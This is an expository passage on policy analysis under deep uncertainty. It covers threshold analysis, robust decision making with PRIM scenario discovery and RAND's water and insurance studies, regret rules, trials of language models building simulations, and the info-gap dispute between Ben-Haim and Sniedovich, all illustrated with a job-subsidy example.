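The thresholds can also be restated as a question about the economy. If Models A and B have equal weights and Model C has weight w, the average is 5 − 9w. Full expansion is then best if w is below 44%, the pilot if it is between 44% and 67%, and no programme above that. So the minister needs to ask how likely it is that displacement is strong and the taxes eliminate many jobs. Labour economists can debate that much more easily than whether 2 is the right average. A minister might pick a value of w that supports the policy they already wanted, but Parliament and the press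 could then see the number and challenge it.

Thresholds also depend on assumptions. Those of plus and minus 1,000 jobs follow from valuing the lessons of a pilot at 0.5. If the lessons are worth L, the thresholds are 2L and -2L. With L = 1, the equally weighted average of 2 is exactly on the border between full expansion and the pilot. The adviser should therefore state L next to the thresholds.

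For some decisions, the average is good enough. If new evidence ruled out Model C, any weights on A and B would give an average between 2 and 8, and full expansion would be best across that range. An adviser could then report one number and add that the choice of weights doesn't change which option is best.

Another advantage of stating thresholds in jobs rather than weights is that they still apply when the list of models turns out to be incomplete. Suppose relabelled jobs made all three estimates 5,000 too high. The 44% figure would be useless, because it came from those estimates. But full expansion would still require more than 1,000 extra jobs, and the minister could compare that figure with the corrected estimates.

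## Robust decision making and scenario discovery

An adviser can work out the thresholds for the job subsidy with simple algebra, because the payoffs are straight lines with one unknown. That isn't possible for a simulation with 30 uncertain inputs. Robust decision making handles such cases by running models hundreds or thousands of times to find the conditions under which a policy fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, starting in the 1990s.

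### Starting from the plan

Policy analysts usually agree on a forecast of the most likely future, then recommend the policy that does best in that future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this approach "predict-then-act". It works well if the forecast is accurate and everyone accepts it. Otherwise, the parties may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or agree on a policy that fails because the forecast is wrong.

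In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan, often one that an organisation already has, and search for futures in which it does badly. They then ask what someone would have to believe about the world to choose a different plan.

Robust decision making grew out of an argument about the combat simulations that RAND used in the early 1980s to advise on military strategy and weapons purchases. In April 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British fleet sailed south. Sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict how the war would go before the fleet arrived. The supporters declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

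In 1993, Bankes distinguished two kinds of models. Some gather the known facts into a substitute for the real world and can make predictions once validated. Others, which he called exploratory, only show what follows from a set of assumptions. An exploratory model can be useful even if no single run is credible, provided that the analyst runs it under many different assumptions and looks for patterns in the results.

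This approach is best justified under deep uncertainty, when the parties don't know or can't agree on the model or the probabilities. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. People who disagree about a model can still agree about a policy. Supporters of Models A and B would both choose full expansion of the subsidy, so an adviser who insisted on settling which model is right first would delay them needlessly. A supporter of Model C would object, and the analysis should show what that objection depends on.

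Lempert and colleagues divide the work into four steps. First, the parties set out their goals, the options, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them. For the subsidy, the goal is total employment, the options are full expansion, a pilot and no programme, and the main uncertain factor is how many jobs the scheme displaces. Second, the analysts run each option through many combinations of assumptions and store every result. Third, they look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Fourth, they compare what the parties would gain and lose by switching to another option. The parties can then revise the plan and test it again. The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning it lists first actions, signs to watch for, and what to do if those signs appear.

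Structural uncertainty enters at the first step, with the choice of models. Model A leaves out displacement, so even ten thousand runs of it would never produce a future in which competitors lose workers.

### Finding the conditions for failure

Analysts can find the failures by looking at a graph when only one or two inputs are uncertain. With more uncertain inputs, they usually need an algorithm, and using one for this purpose is called scenario discovery.

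The adviser first decides what counts as failure and labels every run. For full expansion, failure could mean that total employment falls. The most common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), searches for a "box", meaning a range of values for each input, in which failures are concentrated. It starts with a box that contains all the runs. For each input, it tests cutting a thin slice, typically about 5% of the remaining runs, from the top or bottom of the range. It makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut has little effect on the result. The adviser picks one box from the resulting series of shrinking boxes and describes it in words.

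Coverage and density help with picking a box. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines coverage as the percentage of all failures that fall inside the box, and density as the percentage of runs inside the box that are failures.

Suppose an adviser runs full expansion 1,000 times with different assumptions about displacement, taxes, wages and other inputs, and employment falls in 200 of the runs. The first cut might remove the 50 runs with the weakest displacement. If none of them failed, the proportion of failures in the box rises from 20% to 200/950, or 21%. After about 33 cuts, each removing about 5% of the remaining runs, the box contains 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or 83%.

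The adviser could then report that full expansion usually costs jobs if subsidised firms take most of their new workers from competitors and the extra taxes fall mainly on employers. "Usually" is necessary because 30 of the runs in the box succeeded. The report should also mention the 50 failures outside the box, which don't fit this description. An earlier, larger box might have contained 300 runs with 180 failures, for 90% coverage but only 60% density. A minister may prefer the larger box if the main aim is to avoid surprises, or the smaller one if the priority is a clear warning sign.

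Some analysts instead use decision trees, which split the runs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. *REDS* (2019) cites a comparison that found PRIM more interactive and its results less work to tidy up. But each side of a PRIM box restricts only one input, which is a disadvantage for a policy like the subsidy. If displacement and taxes each destroy some jobs, success depends on the total lost, so the boundary between success and failure is diagonal and a box fits it badly. Researchers have developed a version of PRIM that can tilt the box, but its results are harder to put into words because each side then depends on several inputs.

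The adviser can also treat the choice of model as an input. A box might then read "Model C, whatever happens to wages", and the minister would learn from it that model structure matters more than anything else in the analysis.

Robust decision making requires someone to choose the range of each input, and these ranges can act as hidden probabilities, even though supporters often present the method as a way to avoid assigning them. In the earlier formula u = 8 − 12d, u is the effect on employment in thousands of jobs and d is the combined strength of displacement and taxes. Full expansion reduces employment when d is above 2/3. If the adviser spreads the runs evenly between d = 0 and d = 1, a third of them fail. If the range stops at 0.8, only 17% fail, and if it stops at 0.6, none do. A minister who reads that the policy failed in 17% of runs will probably take this as the chance of failure,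 although it mostly reflects the range the adviser chose.

The threshold of 2/3 is the same for the first two ranges, so the adviser should report it first and treat the percentages as a description of the experiment. But using the third range, the adviser would find no weakness, so ranges should extend past the values that anyone in the debate considers likely. Info-gap analysis tries to avoid fixed ranges by calculating how wrong a best estimate can be before an option fails.

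Once the parties know which conditions matter, they can also bring in probabilities by comparing their own beliefs with a threshold, such as the 44% weight on Model C.

### A water plan for Southern California

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, is a standard example of the method. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan, which did not include the effects of climate change, to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, which differed in the climate, the cost of imported water, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and other conditions. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the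 200 futures.

Most of the plan's failures occurred when three of the six uncertain factors coincided: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaks into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested revised plans. One kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and take action if the gap grew too large. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also recycled more water and stored more from wet years. That plan failed in 25 cases. Making every proposed improvement at once would have eliminated almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. According to RAND, even local residents who doubted climate change supported the revised plan.

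The drop from 120 to 25 failures occurred in simulations, which assume that the agency will check every five years and act on what it finds. A budget crisis or a change of management could prevent this. RAND ran all the cases on one computer model, so they mainly explore uncertainty about that model's inputs.

A second RAND project shows more clearly what can happen when an assumption stays fixed. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 other inputs over thousands of runs. The two inputs that mattered most were the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the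 share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. The official estimates had depended on a guess about how politicians would behave, which more data on terrorism could not have corrected.

### Choosing an option

Knowing where each option fails isn't enough to choose one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and three of the best known each lead to a different choice for the subsidy. In this table, regret is how far an option's payoff under a model falls below the best payoff available under that model.

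| Option | Average payoff | Regret under A / B / C | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expansion | 2 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 | -4 |
| Pilot | 1.5 | 3.5 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 3.5 | -1.5 |
| No programme | 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 | 0 |

A minister who weights the models equally and wants the highest average would choose full expansion. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule selects the pilot, the option with the smallest maximum regret. Abraham Wald's maximin rule selects having no programme, the option with the best worst case.

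All three ministers could be using the same models, data and payoffs. An AI adviser that reports only that the pilot is "the robust option" has therefore chosen a decision rule for the minister without saying so. It has to state that rule as well as its models, and can do so in a small table like this one.

Analysts who use robust decision making often prefer a looser rule, choosing the option that keeps regret below a set limit in as many futures as possible. The preferred option can change with the limit. With a limit of 3.5, the pilot is acceptable under all three models and full expansion under only two. With a limit of 1, full expansion is still acceptable under two models but the pilot under only one. The adviser should get the limit from the minister before running the analysis, as RAND did with the water agency's 20% limit.

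Under minimax regret, removing an option that the rule would not have selected can change the recommendation, and an adviser should check for this. Suppose the government has already promised some kind of subsidy, which rules out "no programme". The best remaining payoff under Model C is the pilot's -1.5, so the largest regret for full expansion falls from 4 to 2.5. The pilot's largest regret is still 3.5, so removing the most cautious option shifts the recommendation from the pilot to the bolder full expansion.

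The result also depends on which models the adviser ran. Adding an optimistic Model D with an effect of +14 would raise the pilot's largest regret to 6.5 and leave that of full expansion at 4, so the choice would again switch to full expansion. Splitting Model A into two near-identical versions changes the average but not the regret or the worst case, because the regret and worst-case rules depend only on the extremes and not on how many models support a conclusion. An AI adviser that can write dozens of models is likely to produce an extreme one, so it needs to explain why it included each model that determines the result.

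Looking for a better option may be more productive than arguing about the rule. Suppose the government expands the subsidy but reviews it after a year, and cancels it if competitors are losing workers. Suppose also that the review costs the equivalent of 1,000 jobs under Models A and B, and that cancelling early limits the loss under Model C to 1,000 jobs. The payoffs are then 7, 1 and -1. The average is about 2.3 and the largest regret is 1, so the averaging and regret rules would both select this option, while the worst-case rule would still select no programme. This works only if the government can detect displacement within a year, so it would have to start collecting data on unsubsidised competitors before the expansion begins.

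### A hundred climate-economy models

The 2026 study by Rennels and colleagues applies the regret rule to the structure of integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate. Climate economists use these models to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. The team combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage, which gives 100 structures. They calculated the best emissions path for each structure, then tested every path in all 100 structures.

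The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C, while the worst combination of path and structure reaches 5°C. The path with the highest average welfare, when all the structures have equal weight, reaches net zero nearly 30 years later.

The team attributes this to a large difference in regret between emitting too much carbon and emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets come from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

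The comparison with equal weights is less informative than it looks. An option's average regret equals the average of the best possible payoffs, which is the same for every option, minus the option's own average payoff, so ranking options by average regret is the same as ranking them by average payoff. For the subsidy, the average regrets are 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3, and full expansion comes first either way. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret among their 100 candidates, and it reaches zero emissions in 2050, the same date as the minimax regret path. The path that takes nearly 30 years longer came from a separate optimisation that could choose a path outside the list. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the list of candidates rather than from the minimax regret criterion.

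The choice of structures also affects which futures a study finds. Both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same model and differ only in when large-scale carbon removal becomes possible. Because the study used five estimates of damage but essentially one of costs, it was more likely to find futures in which the world does too little than ones in which it does too much. The team acknowledges that it could explore costs much less fully than damages.

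The team also had to correct one of the damage estimates by hand. In the original version, cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland could eventually gain thousands of times their baseline national income from warming, enough to outweigh catastrophic losses in hot countries. The team capped these gains at 500%. Some cap is clearly necessary, but a rule that depends on extremes is sensitive to where the cap is set.

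Finally, the paths are fixed from the start, so nobody in the simulation learns or changes course. The water agency gained most from being able to adapt, and that ability could matter even more for a policy that runs for centuries.

An older study suggests a partial remedy for the problem of which futures get tested. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes an analysis that compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 simulated futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers concluded that the combination was more robust after examining only six of those inputs, so they had an algorithm search the others for a plausible future that would contradict the conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. An AI adviser could run such a search routinely with little effort. But the search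 can only vary inputs already in the model, so it would not have found displacement in Model A.

### Language models as model builders

Robust decision making is expensive, mainly because someone has to build the models, and Lempert notes that many decision makers cannot afford it. A language model that could turn a conversation into a working simulation would remove much of the expense. Several teams tested parts of this idea in 2026.

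Pei and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn written descriptions of two invented problems into lists of variables and uncertainties, and then into Python programs. One problem was about a town that pollutes its lake, and the other was about a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. The team wrote a full and a brief version of the electricity problem, and ran each version four times. The specification needed about one correction on average with a full description and 4.5 with the brief one, mostly because the brief one left out information that the researchers then supplied. The programs contained mistakes that a quick look might have missed. For example, the lake program calculated the pollution threshold with an unreliable search and used the wrong random distribution for natural pollution. The programs passed the researchers' tests after one to three further corrections.

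The researchers judged each answer by whether it matched a description they had already written. In one run, the language model suggested that some quantities held constant in the description might change in the long term. The team counted this as an error and had it corrected. They chose not to use the slower "Thinking" version of ChatGPT, partly because it kept adding components that were not in the description. These choices make sense for a test of accuracy, but an adviser on structural uncertainty needs to suggest components the client has left out. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the suggestions, and it involved no real stakeholders or decisions.

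*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested whether language models can identify causal links by giving them 53 tasks that involved turning a text into a diagram of causes and effects. The eight commercial models passed between 75% and 89% of the tasks. In 33% of cases where the instructions limited the size of the diagram, these models added links that didn't belong. Models running on a local computer did so in 49%. Newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark checks a diagram against the text, so a model can get full marks for accurately reproducing a false theory.

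*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) comes closer to testing causal knowledge. On standard test networks, a language model was better at judging the direction of a causal link than at judging whether one existed. The subsidy dispute is over whether a link exists. Everybody agrees that if the scheme and competitors' job losses are linked, the scheme causes the losses. Some of the model's errors came from debatable choices in the test networks, so it may be better at this than its score suggests.

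Human judgments are also hard to use as a standard. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), ten students trained in argumentation assessed 36 causal chains about climate change that a language model had written. They disagreed with language models' verdicts on half of the chains, which is about the rate expected if one side had been guessing. With so few judges and chains, it's hard to tell which side was wrong more often.

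*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) replaced human experts with one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The model chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and gave each three possible states. It then scored how much each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of the others, and rated its confidence in each score. A conventional program used the scores to simulate 10,000 pathways to 2050, varying the scores at random to test how robust the results were. The same model then played ten stakeholders, who selected one pathway under instructions to prefer those that reach net zero.

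Ross and Ross say that this can take days instead of months, and they have published the full transcripts. They present it as a proof of concept and report no comparison with a human panel. The random changes test how much the results depend on the strength of the links between the 15 factors, but not what would happen if the panel had overlooked another factor. Agreement among five characters played by one model is also weak evidence, because they all draw on the same training. Simulated stakeholders also can't do everything that real ones do. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision makers and the public to work out robust solutions together, partly to repair trust between them. Real trade unionists would have no reason to feel bound by a compromise reached with a simulated trade unionist, even though the simulated one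 might raise the right objection.

Stability tests can also give too much reassurance. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) used a language model to help add scenarios, including the withdrawal of a subsidy, to a simulation of how households and firms adopt energy technology. The final checks, across 500 simulated worlds and five random seeds, tested whether the scenarios kept the same ranking and whether the results varied too much. A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about how people respond when a subsidy ends.

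Researchers can test a set of scenarios by generating it from past data and checking whether it includes what happened next. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) did this in *Polyscene* with a program that doesn't use a language model, because in their view stories written by language models often contradict themselves. The program takes a list of rules about what can happen and finds every outcome that a short chain of events can reach. Starting from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, its scenarios included wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries, including all three wars that broke out among them in the following five years. A similar exercise for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The paper dates from October 2026,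 so hindsight may have influenced the rules even though the starting data are from 2021. Still, comparing scenarios with later events is a harder test than comparing them with a description the researchers wrote themselves. Researchers could test language models' scenarios the same way, using events that happened after the models were trained.

Only one of these trials gave a language-model simulation to people with a real plan to improve. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulated the evacuation of an outdoor graduation ceremony with 12,278 agents, whose decisions came from a small language model. Five emergency planners from one university tried out different exits, announcements and police positions, and could question individual agents about their choices. In a simulated shooting, the planners saw agents who needed a ramp cross the whole stadium because only one accessible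 exit was available. The planners had not raised this problem in their earlier exercises.

The simulation was unrealistic in other ways. During the shooting, agents gathered in orderly groups when real people would have scattered. One planner questioned the agents and worked out that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another found the agents' answers too similar. Li and colleagues have not validated the system outside this setting, and its casualty figures deserve little trust. But the planners could still act on the problem with the ramp, since they could confirm it with a map of the stadium.

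## Info-gap analysis and the dispute over it

In info-gap analysis, the analyst starts from a best estimate, states what result would be acceptable, and calculates how wrong the estimate can be before each option falls short of that result. Unlike robust decision making, the method does not need fixed input ranges.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap analysis for decisions where nobody can supply reliable probabilities or identify a worst case. The blog Integration and Implementation Insights (2019) describes an information gap as the difference between what you know and what you need to know to decide responsibly. Analysts have applied the method to flood defences, wildlife conservation, tuberculosis and monetary policy. Moshe Sniedovich, a Melbourne mathematician who calls it "voodoo decision making", has persistently opposed it since 2006.

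### Robustness as tolerated error

An info-gap analysis needs a model, R(d, u), which gives the outcome of option d when the unknown quantity is u. It also needs a requirement r, the lowest acceptable outcome, and a family of nested sets U(h) around a best estimate û. The set contains only û when h is 0 and takes in values further from û as h grows. h has no upper limit, and the analyst assigns no probabilities to the values inside a set.

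The robustness of an option is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

ĥ(d, r) = the largest h for which R(d, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h).

Suppose an adviser trusts Model A most, starts from its estimate of +8 (in thousands of jobs), and measures error in units of 2, Model A's standard error. U(h) then runs from 8 − 2h to 8 + 2h. Full expansion does worst at the bottom of this range, where its payoff is 8 − 2h. That payoff equals r when h = (8 − r)/2, which is full expansion's robustness. The pilot's worst payoff is 0.5(8 − 2h) + 0.5 = 4.5 − h, so its robustness is 4.5 − r.

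| Required payoff r | Full expansion | Pilot | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.5 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4 | Fails |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Fails |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Fails |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 0 | Fails |
| 8 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" means that the option misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right. An option has no robustness for the payoff that the estimate predicts (8 for expansion, 4.5 for the pilot), because any error in the wrong direction would make it fall short. A minister who wants some protection against error has to ask for less than the forecast. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* treats the slope of such a curve as the cost of robustness. Each extra unit of robustness means requiring 2,000 fewer jobs from full expansion and 1,000 fewer from the pilot, which is why the curves cross even though expansion starts higher.

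Full expansion and the pilot are equally robust at r = 1. If the aim is to gain 2,000 jobs, full expansion tolerates more error than the pilot (3 units against 2.5). If the aim is only to avoid a loss, the pilot tolerates more (4.5 against 4). But having no programme avoids a loss whatever the estimate, so a minister with only that aim would choose no programme. The pilot is the most robust of the three options only for requirements between 0 and 1.

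Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, regards this kind of reversal as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. Someone choosing between a familiar option and a promising but less certain one should first ask what they need, then keep the familiar option if it reliably provides that and change if it doesn't. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, as opposed to looking for the best predicted result.

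Errors can also be favourable. The opportuneness function gives the smallest h at which a hoped-for result becomes possible, so lower values are better. For a payoff of 10 to be possible, the estimate would have to be too low by 1 unit under full expansion and by 5.5 under the pilot. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. At r = 1, that would favour full expansion.

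### Is it a worst-case rule?

In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim wrote that maximising robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis". Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, quotes this line and sets out a proof that info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin rule.

Wald's rule treats a decision as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst possible state of the world. Usually the decision maker picks an option, and the score is its payoff. In Sniedovich's version, the decision maker picks both an option and a horizon h, and the score is h, provided the option meets the requirement for every value in U(h). If a minister picks the pilot with h = 4.5, the opponent can choose any u from -1 to 17. The worst of these for the pilot is -1, which gives a payoff of 0 and still meets the requirement. With h = 5, the opponent can choose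 -2, which lowers the payoff to -0.5 and fails the requirement. The robustness is the largest h for which the requirement is met.

The proof is correct, and Ben-Haim's reply doesn't really dispute it. He argues that the two methods answer different questions. A worst-case analysis estimates how bad things could get, which is useful only if somebody can set the limits of what is possible. An info-gap analysis estimates how wrong the model can be before the result becomes unacceptable. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* defends the method on similar grounds, arguing that analysts who can't even describe typical scenarios well usually can't describe the worst one, but policymakers can still say which outcomes they would accept. In a 2009 paper that Sniedovich also quotes, Ben-Haim and co-authors accepted that either method can represent the other mathematically,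 but insisted that real decision makers may still prefer one to the other.

Wald's rule and info-gap analysis belong to the same mathematical family but can give opposite advice. Wald's rule, applied to the payoffs under the three subsidy models, selects the option of no programme, whereas info-gap analysis from Model A with r = 2 selects full expansion.

Sniedovich's proof still matters because info-gap supporters have sometimes presented the method as an escape from worst-case thinking, even though only the worst value within each set U(h) affects the result. Some supporters have also argued that unlimited uncertainty rules out a worst case. This is false in general, since a sine wave goes on forever and still has a lowest value. They would be right about the subsidy, though, because the payoff of full expansion falls without limit as u falls.

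*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), an independent comparison, restates info-gap theory in terms of sets of probabilities. Under mild conditions, every info-gap choice is "maximal", meaning that no rival option has a better expected result under every probability distribution in the set. This is some reassurance, but it depends on the set, whose size someone has chosen.

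### Starting from a doubtful estimate

Sniedovich's other criticism is more serious. Info-gap analysis works outwards from the estimate and stops at the nearest failure. Engineers have used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since the 1960s to find the smallest disturbance that can upset a system whose normal state they know. Under severe uncertainty, however, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and there is no reason to think the truth lies close to it. The method then examines a small neighbourhood around the estimate and leaves the rest unexamined, which Sniedovich calls its "No-man's Land".

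The subsidy shows the problem with measuring structural error in standard errors, as the adviser has done. Its robustness of 4.5 is very safe against sampling error. If Model A were right, sampling error would make its estimate 4.5 standard errors too high only about three times in a million. But Model C's estimate of -4 is 6 units away, beyond the robustness of both programmes at r = 0.

Starting from Model B's estimate of +2 greatly reduces the robustness of both programmes, even though the evidence about the subsidy is unchanged. At r = 0, the robustness of full expansion falls from 4 to 1 and that of the pilot from 4.5 to 1.5. At r = 2, full expansion has zero robustness and the pilot does not meet the requirement even if the estimate is correct. From Model C's estimate, neither programme meets either requirement.

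A robustness figure for a single required payoff also does not show how badly an option fails. In the reviewed expansion described earlier, the review lowers the payoff by the equivalent of 1,000 jobs, and early cancellation limits any loss to that amount. The option reaches a payoff of 0 only if u is at least 1, so its robustness is 3.5, the lowest of the three programmes. Yet under Model C it loses 1, against 1.5 for the pilot and 4 for full expansion. An adviser who reported only the figure for r = 0 would miss this, but the whole curve would show it, because the option's robustness becomes unlimited once the minister can accept a loss of 1.

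Other researchers have raised similar doubts. Sniedovich quotes Hayes and colleagues, who listed four concerns in a 2013 review of info-gap studies in ecology: the results are sensitive to the first estimate, the analysis is local, the choice of error model is arbitrary, and users bring in ideas about plausibility that the theory doesn't contain.

### How far the replies succeed

Ben-Haim denies that the method is local in any damaging sense. He says confidence is justified only near the model when an option's robustness is small, but over a wide area when it is large. The analyst has to judge whether it is large.

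That judgment needs a standard of comparison, however, which the theory doesn't provide. Four and a half units is a lot compared with sampling error but too little to cover the distance between Models A and C. To call the pilot robust, the analyst needs some idea of how wrong the estimate might be, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Some defenders have supplied the missing assumption. In a paper on flood risk, Hall and Harvey (2009) assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29*, objects that Ben-Haim makes no such assumption in his books and presents the method as free of likelihoods. The assumption makes the method reasonable where it holds. It doesn't hold for the subsidy if the three models are equally credible, because an effect near -4 is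 then more likely than one near -1, although it is further from Model A's estimate.

A better reply is Ben-Haim's argument that the more robust option is often also the one more likely to succeed, so an analyst can pick the better bet without knowing any probabilities. The simplest case is a status quo whose result is certain, such as having no programme in the subsidy example. If the status quo meets the requirement, keeping it can't fail, and if it doesn't, changing can't be any less likely to succeed.

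The argument also applies to the two programmes. At r = 0, full expansion succeeds if u is at least 0, and the pilot succeeds if u is at least -1. The pilot therefore has at least as good a chance of success under any probability distribution for u. The starting estimate doesn't affect this ranking, and the curves from Model B's estimate also cross at r = 1. With equal weights on the three models and normally distributed errors, the pilot has a 67% chance of success and full expansion has a 62% chance.

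So the ranking was right, but the robustness figure of 4.5 gave no hint that the pilot would fail a third of the time.

Even the ranking can go wrong when options fail in different directions. Another scheme might meet the requirement unless the effect is above +16, when it would run out of money. Its robustness is (16 − 8)/2 = 4, so an info-gap analyst would prefer the pilot at r = 0. But under the same equal weights, this scheme would almost never fail. Ben-Haim says that robustness stands in for probability in many situations, "though not invariably", so an adviser would have to check whether it does in the case at hand.

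He also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial investors behave as info-gap theory recommends, and that competition would have eliminated them if they were making bad bets. This is weak support for using the method on a national subsidy. Animals and investors make similar bets repeatedly and can learn how wrong their expectations tend to be, whereas a government might introduce such a subsidy only once.

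Critics of info-gap analysis tend to overlook one advantage, which is that the tolerated error covers mistakes from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of. Full expansion can tolerate an error of 8 in Model A's estimate, so if firms relabelled existing jobs and this inflated the estimate by 5, the effect would still be positive, at 3. A weighted average over named models makes no comparable allowance. But the protection depends on the starting estimate, and the same relabelling would turn the effect negative if the analysis started from Model B's.

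Sniedovich has shown that the robustness figure can't measure safety when the estimate is doubtful, but he hasn't shown that knowing how much error a policy can tolerate is useless. Ministers can compare that amount with the rival estimates if someone gives them both.

### A comparison on climate policy

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making to the same problem. They compared paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might pass an unknown threshold and governments can learn about it over time. Jim Hall had published several info-gap studies, and Robert Lempert had helped to invent robust decision making.

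Sniedovich's 2011 review, which covers a draft of the paper, reports that the team modified DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, so that an Atlantic ocean circulation could collapse at great economic cost if carbon dioxide passed an uncertain level. They tested four strategies in 2,662 futures that differed in four uncertain factors.

The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies that aren't sensitive to which future occurs. According to Hall and colleagues, the methods differ in how they order the steps of the analysis, treat losses and gains, and handle imprecise information about probabilities.

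The subsidy example shows the difference in order. An info-gap analyst who starts from Model A stops at the first failure and may never reach Model C. In robust decision making, Model C would be among the failures from the start, as long as someone had included displacement and taxes. Info-gap analysis has a separate function for windfalls, while an analyst who uses regret counts a missed gain as a loss.

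The similar recommendations offer mild support for the methods but little evidence about the climate, because both analyses used the same modified model and any error in its structure would have affected both.

Sniedovich objects that four strategies and 2,662 futures give only about 10,600 results, which a computer can list, so a method that looks only near an estimate was unnecessary. This is a good objection. When an AI adviser has enough computing power to run every future, it should do so and use the robustness curve only as a summary.

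The same review accuses the team of misrepresenting info-gap theory by stating in the draft that neither method strictly ranks the options. Ben-Haim's books do say that the more robust option is preferable. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the method does rank the options for a fixed requirement. When the curves cross, as they do for the subsidy, the ranking depends on the requirement, which the minister has to choose.

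Few governments seem to use either method. *Lost in Projection* found that only two (8.3%) of the climate risk assessments it examined used ideas such as robustness and adaptive planning. One was Gibraltar's, which based its plans on the territory's own vulnerability instead of a single emissions scenario.

### Reporting an info-gap result

An AI adviser could report the subsidy analysis without mentioning horizons or nested sets. Model A estimates 8,000 extra jobs, and full expansion does at least as well as no programme unless that estimate is more than 8,000 jobs too high. For the pilot, the margin is 9,000. Model C's estimate is 12,000 lower than Model A's, a difference larger than either margin.

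The last sentence is the most important, and an adviser that ran only Model A couldn't write it. The adviser should also say why it started from Model A and give the margins measured from the other models' estimates, which are 2,000 and 3,000 jobs for Model B and none for Model C.

The adviser should be equally open about the requirement, because moving r from 0 to 2 reverses the ranking of the two programmes. Setting the requirement is a political choice, and the minister should make it before seeing the curves. An adviser free to pick both the estimate and the requirement could make either programme look more robust.

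The adviser should also state that it values the pilot's lessons at 0.5, because without that value the two programmes' margins would be equal. A minister who wanted no job losses at all, and gave no credit for learning, would have no reason to think the pilot safer in that respect, although any losses from it would be half as large.

Finally, the adviser has to explain how it measured error. Info-gap sets can contain whole functions as well as numbers, so the method can in principle cover doubt about a model's structure, but someone must then choose how to measure the distance between two models. For the subsidy, a more useful scale than standard errors is d, the combined strength of displacement and taxes in the earlier formula u = 8 − 12d. Full expansion avoids a loss up to d = 0.67 and the pilot up to d = 0.75, so both programmes avoid a loss under Model B (d = 0.5) but not under Model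 C (d = 1). Reporting robustness as "4.5 standard errors" would have hidden this difference between the models.

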